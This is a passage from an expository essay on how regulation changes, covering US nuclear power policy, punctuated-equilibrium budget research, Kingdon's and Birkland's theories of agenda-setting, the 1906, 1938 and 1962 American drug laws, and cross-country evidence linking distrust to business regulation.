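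Anderson was also angry about the Detroit permit. He used the bill to make the expert safety panel permanent and to require publication of its reports on licence applications and a public hearing on every proposed reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them to get the insurance. So the law that protected the industry from lawsuits also gave its future opponents documents and a place to cross-examine engineers. In the theory, critics usually gain access through outside pressure, but here Anderson, one of nuclear power's strongest supporters in Congress, gave it to them more than a decade before most of them used it.

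### How the image changed

Nuclear power had an excellent reputation in the 1950s. The few early polls were highly favourable, and in 1958 *National Geographic* promised "a vastly different and better tomorrow for all mankind". In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Baumgartner and Jones treat the phrase as what Americans believed at the time, but Walker and Wellock point out that neither the AEC nor the industry shared Strauss's view, because both knew how expensive the plants would be.

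Nuclear weapons did the first serious damage to support for nuclear power. Atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout over populated areas, and scientists argued in public about how harmful small doses were. By the early 1960s people had become more worried about radiation from any source, including power stations. Expert committees lowered their recommended limits, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tightened its own standards, although no reactor accident had prompted the change.

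The industry then grew quickly. In December 1963 General Electric sold a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes such sales as loss leaders, on which the manufacturer was prepared to lose heavily to win the market. Utilities ordered dozens of reactors over the following years. Each one needed a site and a public hearing, and many met local opposition.

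Cairney dates organised opposition to the late 1960s, when environmentalists and local activists joined nuclear scientists who had concerns about safety. Without a major disaster to cite, they could still describe a possible one, and the AEC had helped them by publishing a worst-case accident scenario. *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* (1990) notes that nuclear policy is unusual for historians because it involves events that have never happened.

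### Courts, hearings and the end of the AEC

From January 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC applied the law narrowly. Its licensing boards had to consider environmental effects only if somebody raised them, and the commission accepted other agencies' standards on matters such as water quality. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, sued, partly because they feared that warm water from the plant would harm the bay.

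In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC now had to weigh each plant's environmental costs and benefits itself. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, did not appeal, and that autumn he told industry executives that the agency existed to serve the public interest, not theirs. The extra reviews delayed licences for many months. Congress had not written the law specifically for reactors. No accident prompted the change, which resembles what Eisner calls conversion.

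The argument about reactor safety was more technical. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system must flood the core before the fuel melts. Engineers had expected the emergency water to reach the model core in small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, but it failed to do so. The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971, and opponents challenged them in one licensing hearing after another. The AEC opened a single national hearing in January 1972, hoping to settle the matter.

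The hearing lasted 125 days, spread over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Lawyers and physicists working with the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, questioned engineers from the AEC's own laboratories, some of whom said they doubted the rules. The final rules, issued in December 1973, made fairly modest changes. For example, they lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and made companies calculate more cautiously. The hearing damaged the AEC's reputation more than it changed the rules, because the agency's authority rested on expertise and its own experts had disagreed with it in public.

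Congress broke up the AEC in October 1974. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handled licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over research and promotion. Critics had wanted this for years, and Walker and Wellock agree that the AEC's conflicting duties had gradually undermined confidence in its safety work. But the law also followed the Arab oil embargo of 1973, which had made new energy supplies urgent. Supporters of nuclear power also had reason to vote for it, because it created an agency dedicated to energy research and a regulator that the public might believe. Its passage is therefore weak evidence that Congress had turned against the industry. Congress's decision in 1977 to abolish the Joint Committee and divide its work among several committees is better evidence.

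In June 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. This conditional moratorium, step 6 on the strictness scale, was the clearest tightening and came nearly three years before Three Mile Island. But Californians rejected a tougher ballot measure that same month by about two to one, and voters in six other states turned down similar proposals in November.

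### What Baumgartner and Jones measured

Because any historian can arrange events like these into a story of collapse, Baumgartner and Jones built data series covering several decades. They coded the tone of article titles on nuclear power in the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of American magazines, by asking whether an industry leader would have been pleased to see them. They compared this series with the number and tone of congressional hearings and with the committees that held them. If the theory is right, the tone should worsen and the number of venues should grow at about the same time, and policy should then change.

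That is broadly what happened. According to Cairney's summary, negative articles had begun to outnumber positive ones by the 1970s, more congressional committees had become involved, and Congress had become increasingly critical. The book extended the method to eight issues, including pesticides, smoking and car safety. Baumgartner and Jones also collected data on how serious each problem was, which they called "reality checks", and found that attention often did not simply follow harm.

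As the crime example showed, trends that move together cannot show which one caused the others. Magazine titles also reflect what editors chose to print, which for nuclear power differed greatly from what the public thought. The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* (1985) reports that just before Three Mile Island the public still favoured building more plants by 53 percent to 29 percent. By then the industry had already lost much of its protection in the courts, in Congress and in California, so its troubles did not begin with a collapse in public trust.

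Utilities had also lost interest in new reactors. They ordered about 40 in 1973, but only four in 1975 and two in 1978, and they later cancelled every order placed after 1973.

### What Three Mile Island added

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, but two days later the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left.

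Opponents of new plants became a majority only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to The Wilson Quarterly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, then required better training, clearer control rooms and detailed emergency plans. These changes were expensive for plants already under construction. The emergency plans also depended on local governments, which gave opponents another way to fight a plant. On Long Island, Suffolk County refused in 1983 to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant, and the finished reactor never entered commercial service.

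Congress did much less. In November 1979 the House voted down a six-month halt to construction permits. A presidential commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, and Congress kept the five. Lawmakers did add requirements on emergency planning, but nuclear plants already needed a federal licence, so the industry did not move up a step. (The political scientist Thomas Birkland has compared this weak response with the stronger one to oil spills.)

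Most of the insiders had not changed their minds either. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, found few dissenters among the decision makers surveyed in 1980, even as hearings multiplied and officials grew more suspicious of the industry's proposals. An industry can apparently lose its policy monopoly even when the people who ran that monopoly still believe they were right.

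Three Mile Island made it much harder for the industry to recover, but the fall in orders after 1973, the break-up of the AEC and California's moratorium all came before the accident. Earlier accidents had led to even less new law. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation. The fire burned cables that controlled important safety equipment. The NRC took five years to turn the lessons from the fire into binding rules.

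### Politics or economics?

The fall in orders also has an economic explanation. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Energy in the United States* (Nivola, 2004) questions the common belief that the industry's troubles were more political than economic. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock. Interest rates rose, which made nuclear plants much more expensive because most of their cost comes before they sell any power. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, and environmental lawsuits over reactors cannot explain those cancellations.

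Politics and economics are hard to separate here, since a court ruling that delays a plant also adds years of interest payments. The comparison with France helps a little. Delmas and Heiman argue in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* that the backlash was widespread in both countries but affected their programmes differently because their institutions differed. French opponents could hold large demonstrations, but they had no equivalent of the American licensing hearings, and a state-owned utility kept building. France also had little coal or oil of its own, which made the economic case for reactors stronger there. Still, the comparison supports a central part of the theory, that a worse image does an industry limited harm if critics cannot find a venue with the power to act on it.

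### Many tiny changes and a few enormous ones

Evidence from one industry isn't enough to show that policy in general changes this way. Baumgartner and Jones turned to budgets because governments set them every year and in numbers. Baumgartner and colleagues calculated the yearly change, adjusted for inflation, in each of sixty categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2003.

If governments adjusted smoothly to events, these changes would form roughly a bell curve, with many small changes, a fair number of moderate ones and almost no huge ones. The actual distribution had a tall, thin peak near zero, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would have and far more extreme ones, including some increases of more than 160 percent in a single year.

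Statisticians measure this shape with kurtosis, which shows how much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values. Kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers of the values' distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives large distances much more weight. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, however wide it is, and a higher number usually means a sharper peak and fatter tails.

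The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues pooled budgets from several Western democracies and found it under both presidential and parliamentary systems. They described it with a power function, in which every doubling in the size of a change makes it rarer by the same factor. Extreme changes would be far rarer under a bell curve, where only about one change in 1.7 million is at least five standard deviations from the average. They also found that local budgets changed less abruptly than national ones.

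Their proposed law may be too precise. In a 2020 article, summarised in PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead*, Jones himself, Matthias Fatke and Christian Breunig warned that a common way of identifying power functions on a graph can mislead. The fat tails do not depend on that graph, but their exact mathematical form is less certain.

### Pressure that builds up

A threshold can produce such a pattern. Suppose that problems put some pressure on a government every year, but passing a law takes so much effort that the government does nothing until 10 units of pressure have built up, and then responds to all of it at once. In this invented example, a small accident adds 4 units in year 2 and an identical one adds 4 in year 7.

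| Year | New pressure | Pressure stored so far | Change in law without a threshold | Change in law with a threshold of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Without a threshold, the changes in law have a kurtosis of 2.9, about the same as a bell curve. With a threshold, the same pressures produce a kurtosis of 8.1. The accident in year 2 has no visible effect, so anyone who studied only that year would dismiss accidents. An identical accident in year 7 seems to cause a change three times its own size, which would lead anyone who studied only that year to overrate them.

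If thresholds matter, laws and budgets, which are hard to pass, should change more abruptly than hearings or news coverage, which are easy to start. Baumgartner and colleagues report that pattern in American data. The model may also explain why Congress did so little after Three Mile Island, since the court ruling, the new regulator and the end of the Joint Committee had released much of the pressure before the accident.

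That explanation counts for little because nobody can measure stored pressure directly. After any accident, an analyst can decide that the pressure was high if a law followed and low if none did. The budget data can also be explained without a threshold. If nine programmes in ten vary by about 5 percent a year and the tenth by 25 percent, each following its own bell curve, their combined changes have a kurtosis of about 16. Budgets are also an unreliable guide to safety rules, since a regulator can become much stricter while its spending hardly changes, as the AEC did after the Calvert Cliffs ruling.

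### What the theory can predict

Baumgartner and his colleagues write that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". They expect a large change to be under way somewhere in government almost all the time, but they cannot use the theory to predict in which field. Someone who understood the theory perfectly in 1965 could have listed the nuclear industry's weak points, including an agency with conflicting duties and a licensing process open to the public, but could not have predicted that the changes would come in 1971 and 1974.

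It also doesn't reliably predict whether rules will tighten or loosen. The 1954 Act was an abrupt change that opened a closed technology to private companies. In 1978, a year before Three Mile Island, Congress began dismantling federal control of airline fares and routes after critics convinced it that the regulator was protecting airlines from competition. Cairney lists airlines and trucking with nuclear power and pesticides among the policy monopolies that broke down or changed radically. In transport, the collapse led to lighter rules, and nuclear licensing has also loosened in recent years.

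Critics who move a dispute to a new venue can also lose there. Baumgartner and colleagues cite Virginie Guiraudon's research on immigration policy in Europe, where groups supporting migrants won cases in national courts and their opponents then used European Union institutions to weaken those victories.

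## How a disaster becomes a statute: medicines

Punctuated equilibrium describes how policy jumps, but it can't explain why Congress acts after one accident and ignores another. The political scientist John Kingdon studied that question. Between 1976 and 1979 he held 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in Washington who worked on health or transport, and asked which subjects were taking up their time and why. American drug law is a good test of his answer. Congress passed major drug laws in 1906, 1938 and 1962, each after a scandal or disaster. The bills proposed before each event survive, so anyone can check what they contained.

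### Problems, proposals and politics

The people Kingdon interviewed did not describe a government that noticed a problem, looked for solutions and picked one. They described three kinds of activity that mostly went on separately, which he called streams:

- The problem stream consists of conditions that officials think they ought to do something about. They hear of them through statistics, complaints about existing programmes, and crises.
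- The policy stream consists of proposals. Specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups draft and redraft them, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind.
- The politics stream covers elections, pressure from interest groups and the national mood, meaning what politicians believe the public wants.

A policy window opens when a pressing problem, a ready proposal and enough political support exist at the same time. It may stay open for only a few months, because the public loses interest, officials feel they have done enough, or a key supporter leaves office. If nobody has a workable proposal ready, the chance usually passes.

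In Kingdon's account, the proposal often comes before the problem. Its supporters, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, keep it ready and wait for an event they can present as a reason to pass it. The Board of Trade's inspectors had done this for years before Armagh.

Every law had a problem, a text and a majority, so finding all three afterwards is weak evidence for this account. A better test is whether the text existed before the event but lacked the votes until then.

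### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event", but he used it loosely, for a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland narrowed the term so that he could study such events systematically. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his five-part definition.

The event must be sudden, which leaves the companies and officials responsible little time to prepare an explanation. It must be relatively rare, because people get used to harm that happens every week. It must do harm or reveal that worse harm is possible, so a near miss can qualify. The harm must also be concentrated, or able to be concentrated, on a definable place or group, which gives journalists victims to interview and the victims a reason to organise. Policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the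 same time, so that insiders lose their usual chance to settle the matter before anyone else hears about it.

Birkland called these *potential* focusing events because nobody can know in advance which will have much effect, and many have little. American school shootings, for example, regularly dominate the news but seldom change policy, which DeLeo and colleagues attribute to each side filling the debate with its own account of the problem. They also conclude that Covid-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It dominated the agenda of Congress, but experts had expected a pandemic, and it spread everywhere over many months. They accept that the boundary is blurred, since a fast epidemic can reach the agenda much as an explosion does.

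### Testimony after four kinds of disaster

In his book and a 1998 article for the *Journal of Public Policy*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents over roughly three decades to 1990. His main evidence was testimony at congressional hearings, which should change after an event if the event matters. He coded who spoke, what they talked about, and their tone, meaning broadly whether they supported or criticised the existing policy or the industry.

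The debate did change after disasters, but in different ways depending on the type. An established community of seismologists and engineers used each new earthquake to argue for research and for buildings that could withstand one. Hurricanes had few such advocates, and witnesses talked mostly about relief money. After industrial accidents, environmental groups joined the debate and tried to widen it, while the companies tried to contain it. Testimony on nuclear power was already so divided that after a new accident both sides mostly repeated their earlier arguments.

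The contrast between oil and nuclear power is the best-known result. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been deadlocked for 14 years over an oil-spill law, partly because the two chambers disagreed about overriding stricter state laws, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Birkland argues that the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island drew a weaker response because its effects were intangible and the politics around it were polarised. Television could show oil-soaked birds and otters, but it had no equivalent pictures of radiation.

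Blame probably mattered too. The *Exxon Valdez* had the company's name on its hull, and its captain had been drinking ashore that afternoon and left the bridge before the ship ran aground. Nobody can be blamed for a hurricane in the same way. The political scientist Deborah Stone has argued that people demand action once they see harm as somebody's doing rather than bad luck. Companies therefore have a strong reason to call a disaster unforeseeable.

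Birkland's comparison, however, has only one accident of each kind, *Exxon Valdez* and Three Mile Island, so it cannot separate these causes. The two accidents differed in visible damage, in how divided the politics already were, and in existing law, since every reactor already needed a licence.

### 1906: a law about labels

Members of Congress had been introducing food and drug bills since 1879. In October 1905 the magazine *Collier's* began a series on patent medicines, ready-made remedies that often contained alcohol or opiates and seldom cured anything. The Senate passed a food and drug bill the following February. That same month, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* came out as a book, and its account of Chicago's meat-packing plants disgusted readers. The food and drug bill became law in June, alongside a separate Act on meat inspection.

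Law and Libecap, in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, weigh three explanations for the 1906 law: that reformers wanted to protect consumers, that some producers wanted to handicap their competitors, and that journalists and government chemists stirred up alarm partly for their own benefit. They find some truth in all three, and think the journalists and their allies in government mattered most for the timing.

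The Act banned adulterated and misbranded medicines from interstate trade and made manufacturers name certain dangerous ingredients, such as opium and cocaine, on the label. Officials acted after a product was on sale, by seizing it or prosecuting the maker, which puts the Act at step 3 on the strictness scale. The Act did little about remedies that did not work, although *Collier's* had attacked them. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on misbranding did not cover claims to cure disease. Congress responded the next year by banning claims that were "false and fraudulent", so prosecutors had to show that a seller meant to deceive. The maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold to diabetics as an alternative to insulin, was tried under this rule and acquitted.

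The Act also did not ban dangerous drugs. A company could sell a lethal medicine as long as it matched its stated strength and had an accurate label.

### Five years of a stalled bill

In the spring of 1933 the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Walter Campbell, described these gaps to Rexford Tugwell, the new assistant secretary of agriculture. Tugwell got President Roosevelt's permission to replace the 1906 Act. The law professor David Cavers helped draft the new bill. His paper *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* gives a detailed and openly partisan account of what happened to it.

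The drafters wanted to ban dangerous drugs and false advertising, and to extend the law to cosmetics. They did not propose that officials approve medicines before sale. Cavers thought Congress would never have accepted a general licensing system, and doubted that science was ready for one.

Even the milder bill had opponents in every congressional district, because many food, drug and cosmetics companies operated across the country. Newspapers and magazines depended on these companies' advertising. By Cavers' count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate gallery. The FDA could not legally spend public money to lobby Congress, so it built an exhibition of useless and harmful products. A columnist called it the "Chamber of Horrors", and the industry's complaints brought it more visitors.

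The bill's sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland of New York, was a doctor who preferred to placate opponents with amendments. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 for changes that would have barred the FDA from seizing most misbranded medicines more than once before winning in court. By June 1936 both chambers had passed versions of the bill, but they disagreed over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising. The House rejected a compromise 190 to 70. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, and the House did not act on it for the rest of the year.

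In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready and specialists knew about the problem, but the politics had not moved.

### The elixir

Sulfanilamide was a valuable new drug against streptococcal infections, sold as tablets and powder. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version, and its chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's appearance, flavour and fragrance but did not test it on animals or look up the solvent in the scientific literature. Either step would have revealed the danger. In September the company began shipping 240 gallons of "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

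The patients who died included many children with sore throats. Cavers, writing the following year, reported at least 73 deaths and perhaps more than 90. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives a later total of 105 deaths, including 34 children. FDA staff traced the shipments from state to state and recovered almost all the medicine that patients had not drunk.

The FDA's legal grounds for seizing the product were thin. It was sold as an "elixir", which properly means a solution in alcohol, but it contained no alcohol, so it was misbranded. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it. The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, regretted the deaths but denied "any responsibility on our part", according to the FDA's history of the case.

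This event meets all five parts of Birkland's definition. It was sudden, rare and deadly, its victims were easy to identify, and the public and officials in Washington learned of it within days of each other.

### How the deaths became a case for licensing

The deaths alone did not determine how Congress would respond. It could have banned diethylene glycol in medicines, raised the fines for misbranding or left the matter to the courts. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin (2007) argue in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that the familiar story, in which a tragedy alarms the public and politicians respond with a statute, leaves out the work of turning the tragedy into an argument for a particular kind of regulation.

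Carpenter develops the point in his later history of the FDA, which the political scientist Keith Whittington reviews in *The Conquering Bureaucracy* for Reason. The American Medical Association broke the story, but FDA officials soon took charge of it. They brought reporters along as they hurried across the country to seize bottles, and newspapers wrote of a "race with death". Some early coverage had played down the deaths by misleadingly presenting them as a problem of Black southerners taking a treatment for venereal disease, when the company had sold the elixir nationally and for many ailments. The coverage changed after Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl whom the medicine had killed.

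Officials then blamed a gap in the law. They said that Massengill had been reckless, but that any other company could legally have done the same, and that only a government licensing system for new drugs would prevent a repeat. This explanation turned a scandal about one company into an argument for regulating all of them. The history is also less comfortable than the usual account, because the public paid full attention only when it saw a white child.

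### What the disaster added in 1938

Copeland quickly introduced a short separate bill on new drugs, and the Senate passed it in May 1938 without debate. The House put a fuller version into the main bill, which Roosevelt signed on 25 June, about eight months after the deaths became public.

The new clause required a company to send the government its safety tests, the drug's composition, its manufacturing methods and the proposed label before selling a new drug. Officials could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe. If they did nothing, the application took effect after 60 days, though they could extend that period to 180. The clause moved new medicines from step 3 to step 5.

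None of the bills introduced since 1933 had contained such a rule. Cavers concedes that the elixir could well have reached patients even if Congress had passed the original bill, although the FDA would have had better grounds for seizing it. The clearest difference from Armagh, where Parliament enacted what inspectors had long recommended, is that the most important provision in 1938 came out of the disaster. The drafters had thought it out of reach five years earlier. Congress added it to the waiting bill, and so also enacted many rules that had nothing to do with the elixir, including rules on cosmetics, medical devices and food standards.

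The disaster also had a surprisingly narrow effect, as industries fought over everything unrelated to the elixir much as they would have done without it. In March 1938, with the deaths still recent, Congress settled the dispute over who should regulate advertising in favour of the Federal Trade Commission, which the FDA's supporters considered too weak. Then apple-growers, who feared tighter limits on lead and arsenic residues, persuaded the House to let any of more than 80 district courts suspend the new regulations. Wallace said the old law would be better than a new one with that clause. Negotiators from the two chambers removed the worst of the clause in June.

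### 1962: a bill about prices

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on prices in the drug industry in December 1959. At the first hearings, his staff showed that Schering charged pharmacists about 18 cents for an arthritis tablet that cost the company less than 2 cents.

Kefauver's bill of April 1961 would have made companies license patented drugs to competitors after three years, in return for a royalty, and prove that new drugs worked. He connected the two requirements because a company could charge a high price for a slightly altered drug that was no better than the old one. The bill did not have enough support. In June 1962 members of the Senate Judiciary Committee met without inviting him and agreed on a much weaker version.

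Thalidomide changed that. A German company had sold it as a harmless sedative since 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It reached 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, before the company withdrew it in November 1961. By then it had caused severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 children.

In September 1960, the American company Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. She found the safety evidence poor and later asked about reports of nerve damage. Applications took effect automatically unless officials objected in time, so she had to keep ruling Merrell's incomplete. The company withdrew its application in March 1962.

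On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* ran Kelsey's story on its front page. Kefauver's staff had given it to the reporter, Morton Mintz. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and later that month the Senate passed a strengthened bill by 78 votes to none. Kennedy signed the Kefauver–Harris amendments on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

The case does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, because only the newspaper story was sudden. The harm had built up over four years, nearly all of it abroad, and specialists had known the cause for months before most Americans heard of it. Kefauver's staff had made an old foreign disaster into an American focusing event, and they chose to do so when their bill was in trouble.

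### What each event exposed, and what Congress enacted

The 1962 law required companies to show "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that a drug had the effect they claimed. The thalidomide disaster did not justify this requirement. The drug was dangerous, but it worked as a sedative, and the existing safety law had kept it off the American market.

Other parts of the amendments fitted the disaster better. Merrell had given about 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to more than a thousand American doctors as an experimental drug. *Orphans in the Market* explains that a company could then send a drug to any qualified investigator as long as it labelled the drug experimental. At least 17 affected children were born in the United States, some to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad. The amendments brought trials under FDA control and required investigators, with some exceptions,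 to obtain patients' consent. They also replaced automatic approval with a requirement that the FDA actively approve a drug.

| Law | What the event exposed | What was already waiting | What Congress enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1906 | Filthy meat plants and worthless remedies | General food and drug bills, in various forms since 1879 | Honest labels and a ban on adulteration, with meat inspection in a separate Act |
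| 1938 | A company could legally sell an untested poison | A bill on labels, advertising, cosmetics and food | Most of that bill without the advertising powers, plus safety review of new drugs |
| 1962 | Companies could test drugs on patients with little control | A bill on prices and patents that also required proof that drugs work | Proof that drugs work, control of trials and active approval, but no compulsory patent licences |

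Congress took much of each law from proposals that predated the disaster, which is a good reason to read pending bills, including those on AI, before a disaster happens. But Congress does not pass such proposals whole. Kefauver lost the clause he cared about most, compulsory licensing of patents, because supporters could not plausibly present it as a safety measure, as they could with proof of efficacy.

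The efficacy rule was a large change in practice. The FDA also applied it to drugs already on sale, and by 1984 it had found about three in ten of the 3,443 products it reviewed ineffective. Critics have blamed the rule ever since for slowing new medicines. However, drugs stayed at step 5 on the strictness scale, where they had been since 1938.

Thalidomide also led to different laws in different countries. It injured hundreds of children in Britain, yet the government first set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which began work in 1964 and relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. Parliament did not make licences compulsory until 1968. West Germany, where the drug came from, adopted a full approval system only in 1976. The United States had far fewer victims but was the first to act, and its law was the strongest. It already had an agency with the power to block drugs, and a senator had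 already introduced a bill.

### The reputation of the FDA

Carpenter attributes that strength to the agency's reputation. In *Reputation and Power* (2007), an early outline of his book, he calls the FDA a gatekeeper. Most regulators act on a product once it is on the market, but the FDA can keep it out altogether, which gives a fairly small agency great influence over companies, doctors and researchers. A reputation for protecting patients helped the FDA win this power, and using the power well improved its reputation. In *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he told the Harvard Gazette that people find the agency's reputation compelling because they believe the agency has kept them safe.

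The 1937 deaths and thalidomide both fit this argument. In each case, people heard about a careless company and a competent official in the same story. Trust in the industry fell while trust in its regulator rose, so giving the regulator more power seemed sensible. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission lost the public's trust in the early 1970s, when its own experts contradicted it in public, and Congress broke it up.

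In a review of Carpenter's book, *Power to the People or to the Professionals*, Melnick (2011) puts more weight on the FDA's links with clinical pharmacologists, the doctors who study how drugs act in patients, than on public opinion. The agency adopted their standards. With help from like-minded people in universities and drug companies, officials were using the 1938 Act to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks well before 1962. Opponents objected that the Act covered only safety. The 1962 amendments therefore explicitly authorized what the FDA had already begun to do, which fits the view that regulation develops gradually better than the view that it follows a sudden crisis.

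Kelsey's story has also been exaggerated. The FDA did not discover the danger. As the Cato Institute rightly points out in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Merrell withdrew its own application, and the FDA learned about the birth defects when the public did. But if Kelsey had accepted Merrell's evidence in 1960, Americans could have been buying the drug for a year before anyone linked it to the birth defects.

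Reputation is hard to measure, and the powers an agency ends up with are an unreliable guide to it. According to Cavers, the main question in the 1936 House debate was whether members trusted Tugwell, the politician in charge of the FDA, more than a former colleague who by then sat on the Federal Trade Commission. The House was judging Tugwell rather than the FDA's staff, which was much the same in 1936 as in 1938.

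### Would the laws have passed anyway?

Cavers thought that some new law was coming whatever happened. He saw "seldom reason to doubt" it in the five years before 1938, because companies depended on their customers' goodwill and could not risk being seen to block every reform. They aimed instead for a weak law that looked strong. The FDA's history of the case, by contrast, attributes the Act to the drug and the deaths. The FDA historian Suzanne Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th Anniversary*, also gives the disaster more weight than Cavers did, questioning when, or even whether, the law would have passed without the public support that the drug crisis created.

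Cavers is a strong source on what the drafters wanted and what Congress resisted, but a weaker one on the public mood, because he wrote within months of the vote and blamed the press for keeping people ignorant. He reports that consumer groups were still writing to the FDA after the law passed to ask what had happened to the bill. This makes it hard to believe that widespread public anger got the whole Act passed. Letters from victims' mothers and pressure from women's organisations probably mattered more than general opinion.

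The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the answer differs for different parts of each law. Congress would probably have passed rules on cosmetics and labels by about 1940 without the elixir. But it had no plan to require review of new drugs before sale, and no earlier bill suggests that it was about to adopt one. In 1962 the Senate was already considering a drug bill, so some law was likely. But its committee had just weakened the bill and had no reason to reverse itself until July.

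Some drug disasters led to no statute. In 1930 an adulterated ginger extract, sold as a medicine and drunk for its alcohol during Prohibition, paralysed tens of thousands of Americans, most of them poor men. It had far more victims than the elixir, but no reform bill was before Congress and none followed. In the winter of 1940–41, tablets of another sulfa drug, contaminated with a sedative, killed or injured nearly 300 people. The FDA responded by using its existing powers to tighten its controls on factories.

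## Does distrust by itself produce regulation?

The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 followed scandals with victims people could picture and companies they could blame. But distrust might also change the law without a scandal. If enough voters come to believe that businesses are dishonest, politicians could win support for stricter rules even when nothing has gone badly wrong. Economists have tested a version of this idea by comparing countries, and psychologists have studied how people lose trust.

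### Trust and red tape in 57 countries

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) found that countries whose people trust one another less tend to regulate business more. Its measure of trust comes from the World Values Survey, whose interviewers asked in four rounds between 1981 and 2003 whether most people can be trusted or you need to be very careful in dealing with them. Its main measure of regulation is the number of official steps an entrepreneur had to complete in 1999 to open a business legally.

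Across up to 57 countries, distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in that number. The link held after Aghion and colleagues controlled for income, schooling and population. On their estimates, a country where distrust is 10 percentage points higher has about 15 percent more steps. Distrust of major companies and distrust of civil servants gave similar results. The link with employment law was weaker, partly because Finland, Norway and Sweden combine high trust with rigid rules. The correlation disappeared among poor countries, which the economists attribute partly to former socialist states that had little trust but had recently abolished many controls.

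People in low-trust countries also wanted more government control. In surveys from the 1990s, about 92 percent of Russians and 60 percent of the French thought the government should set wages by law, compared with less than half of people in the Nordic and English-speaking countries. In a 2006 survey of former communist countries, even people who distrusted their own government were about 3 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy than otherwise similar people who trusted it. For distrust of foreign companies, the difference was about 8 points.

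### Why people might want corrupt officials

Aghion and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which people decide how honest to be before they know what rules they will live under:

1. Each person becomes either civic or uncivic, and then either starts a business or does routine work that adds nothing. A business earns its owner between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An uncivic owner also harms everyone else, for example by polluting, and the harm is always greater than 1.
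2. People vote on whether to let anyone open a business or to require an official's permission.
3. Officials come from the same population, so they are as honest as everybody else. Civic officials refuse all applications, because they cannot tell which owners will do harm. Uncivic officials sell permission for a bribe, and only uncivic owners will pay it.

Officials set the bribe at 0.5. A higher bribe would bring in more from each owner, but too few could afford it. In the table, each uncivic owner does harm worth 1.5. The table shows society's total gain or loss, and how much more an uncivic person earns than a civic one under the rule voters choose.

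| Share of people who are civic | Society's gain if anyone can enter | Society's gain if owners need permission | What people vote for | Advantage of being uncivic |
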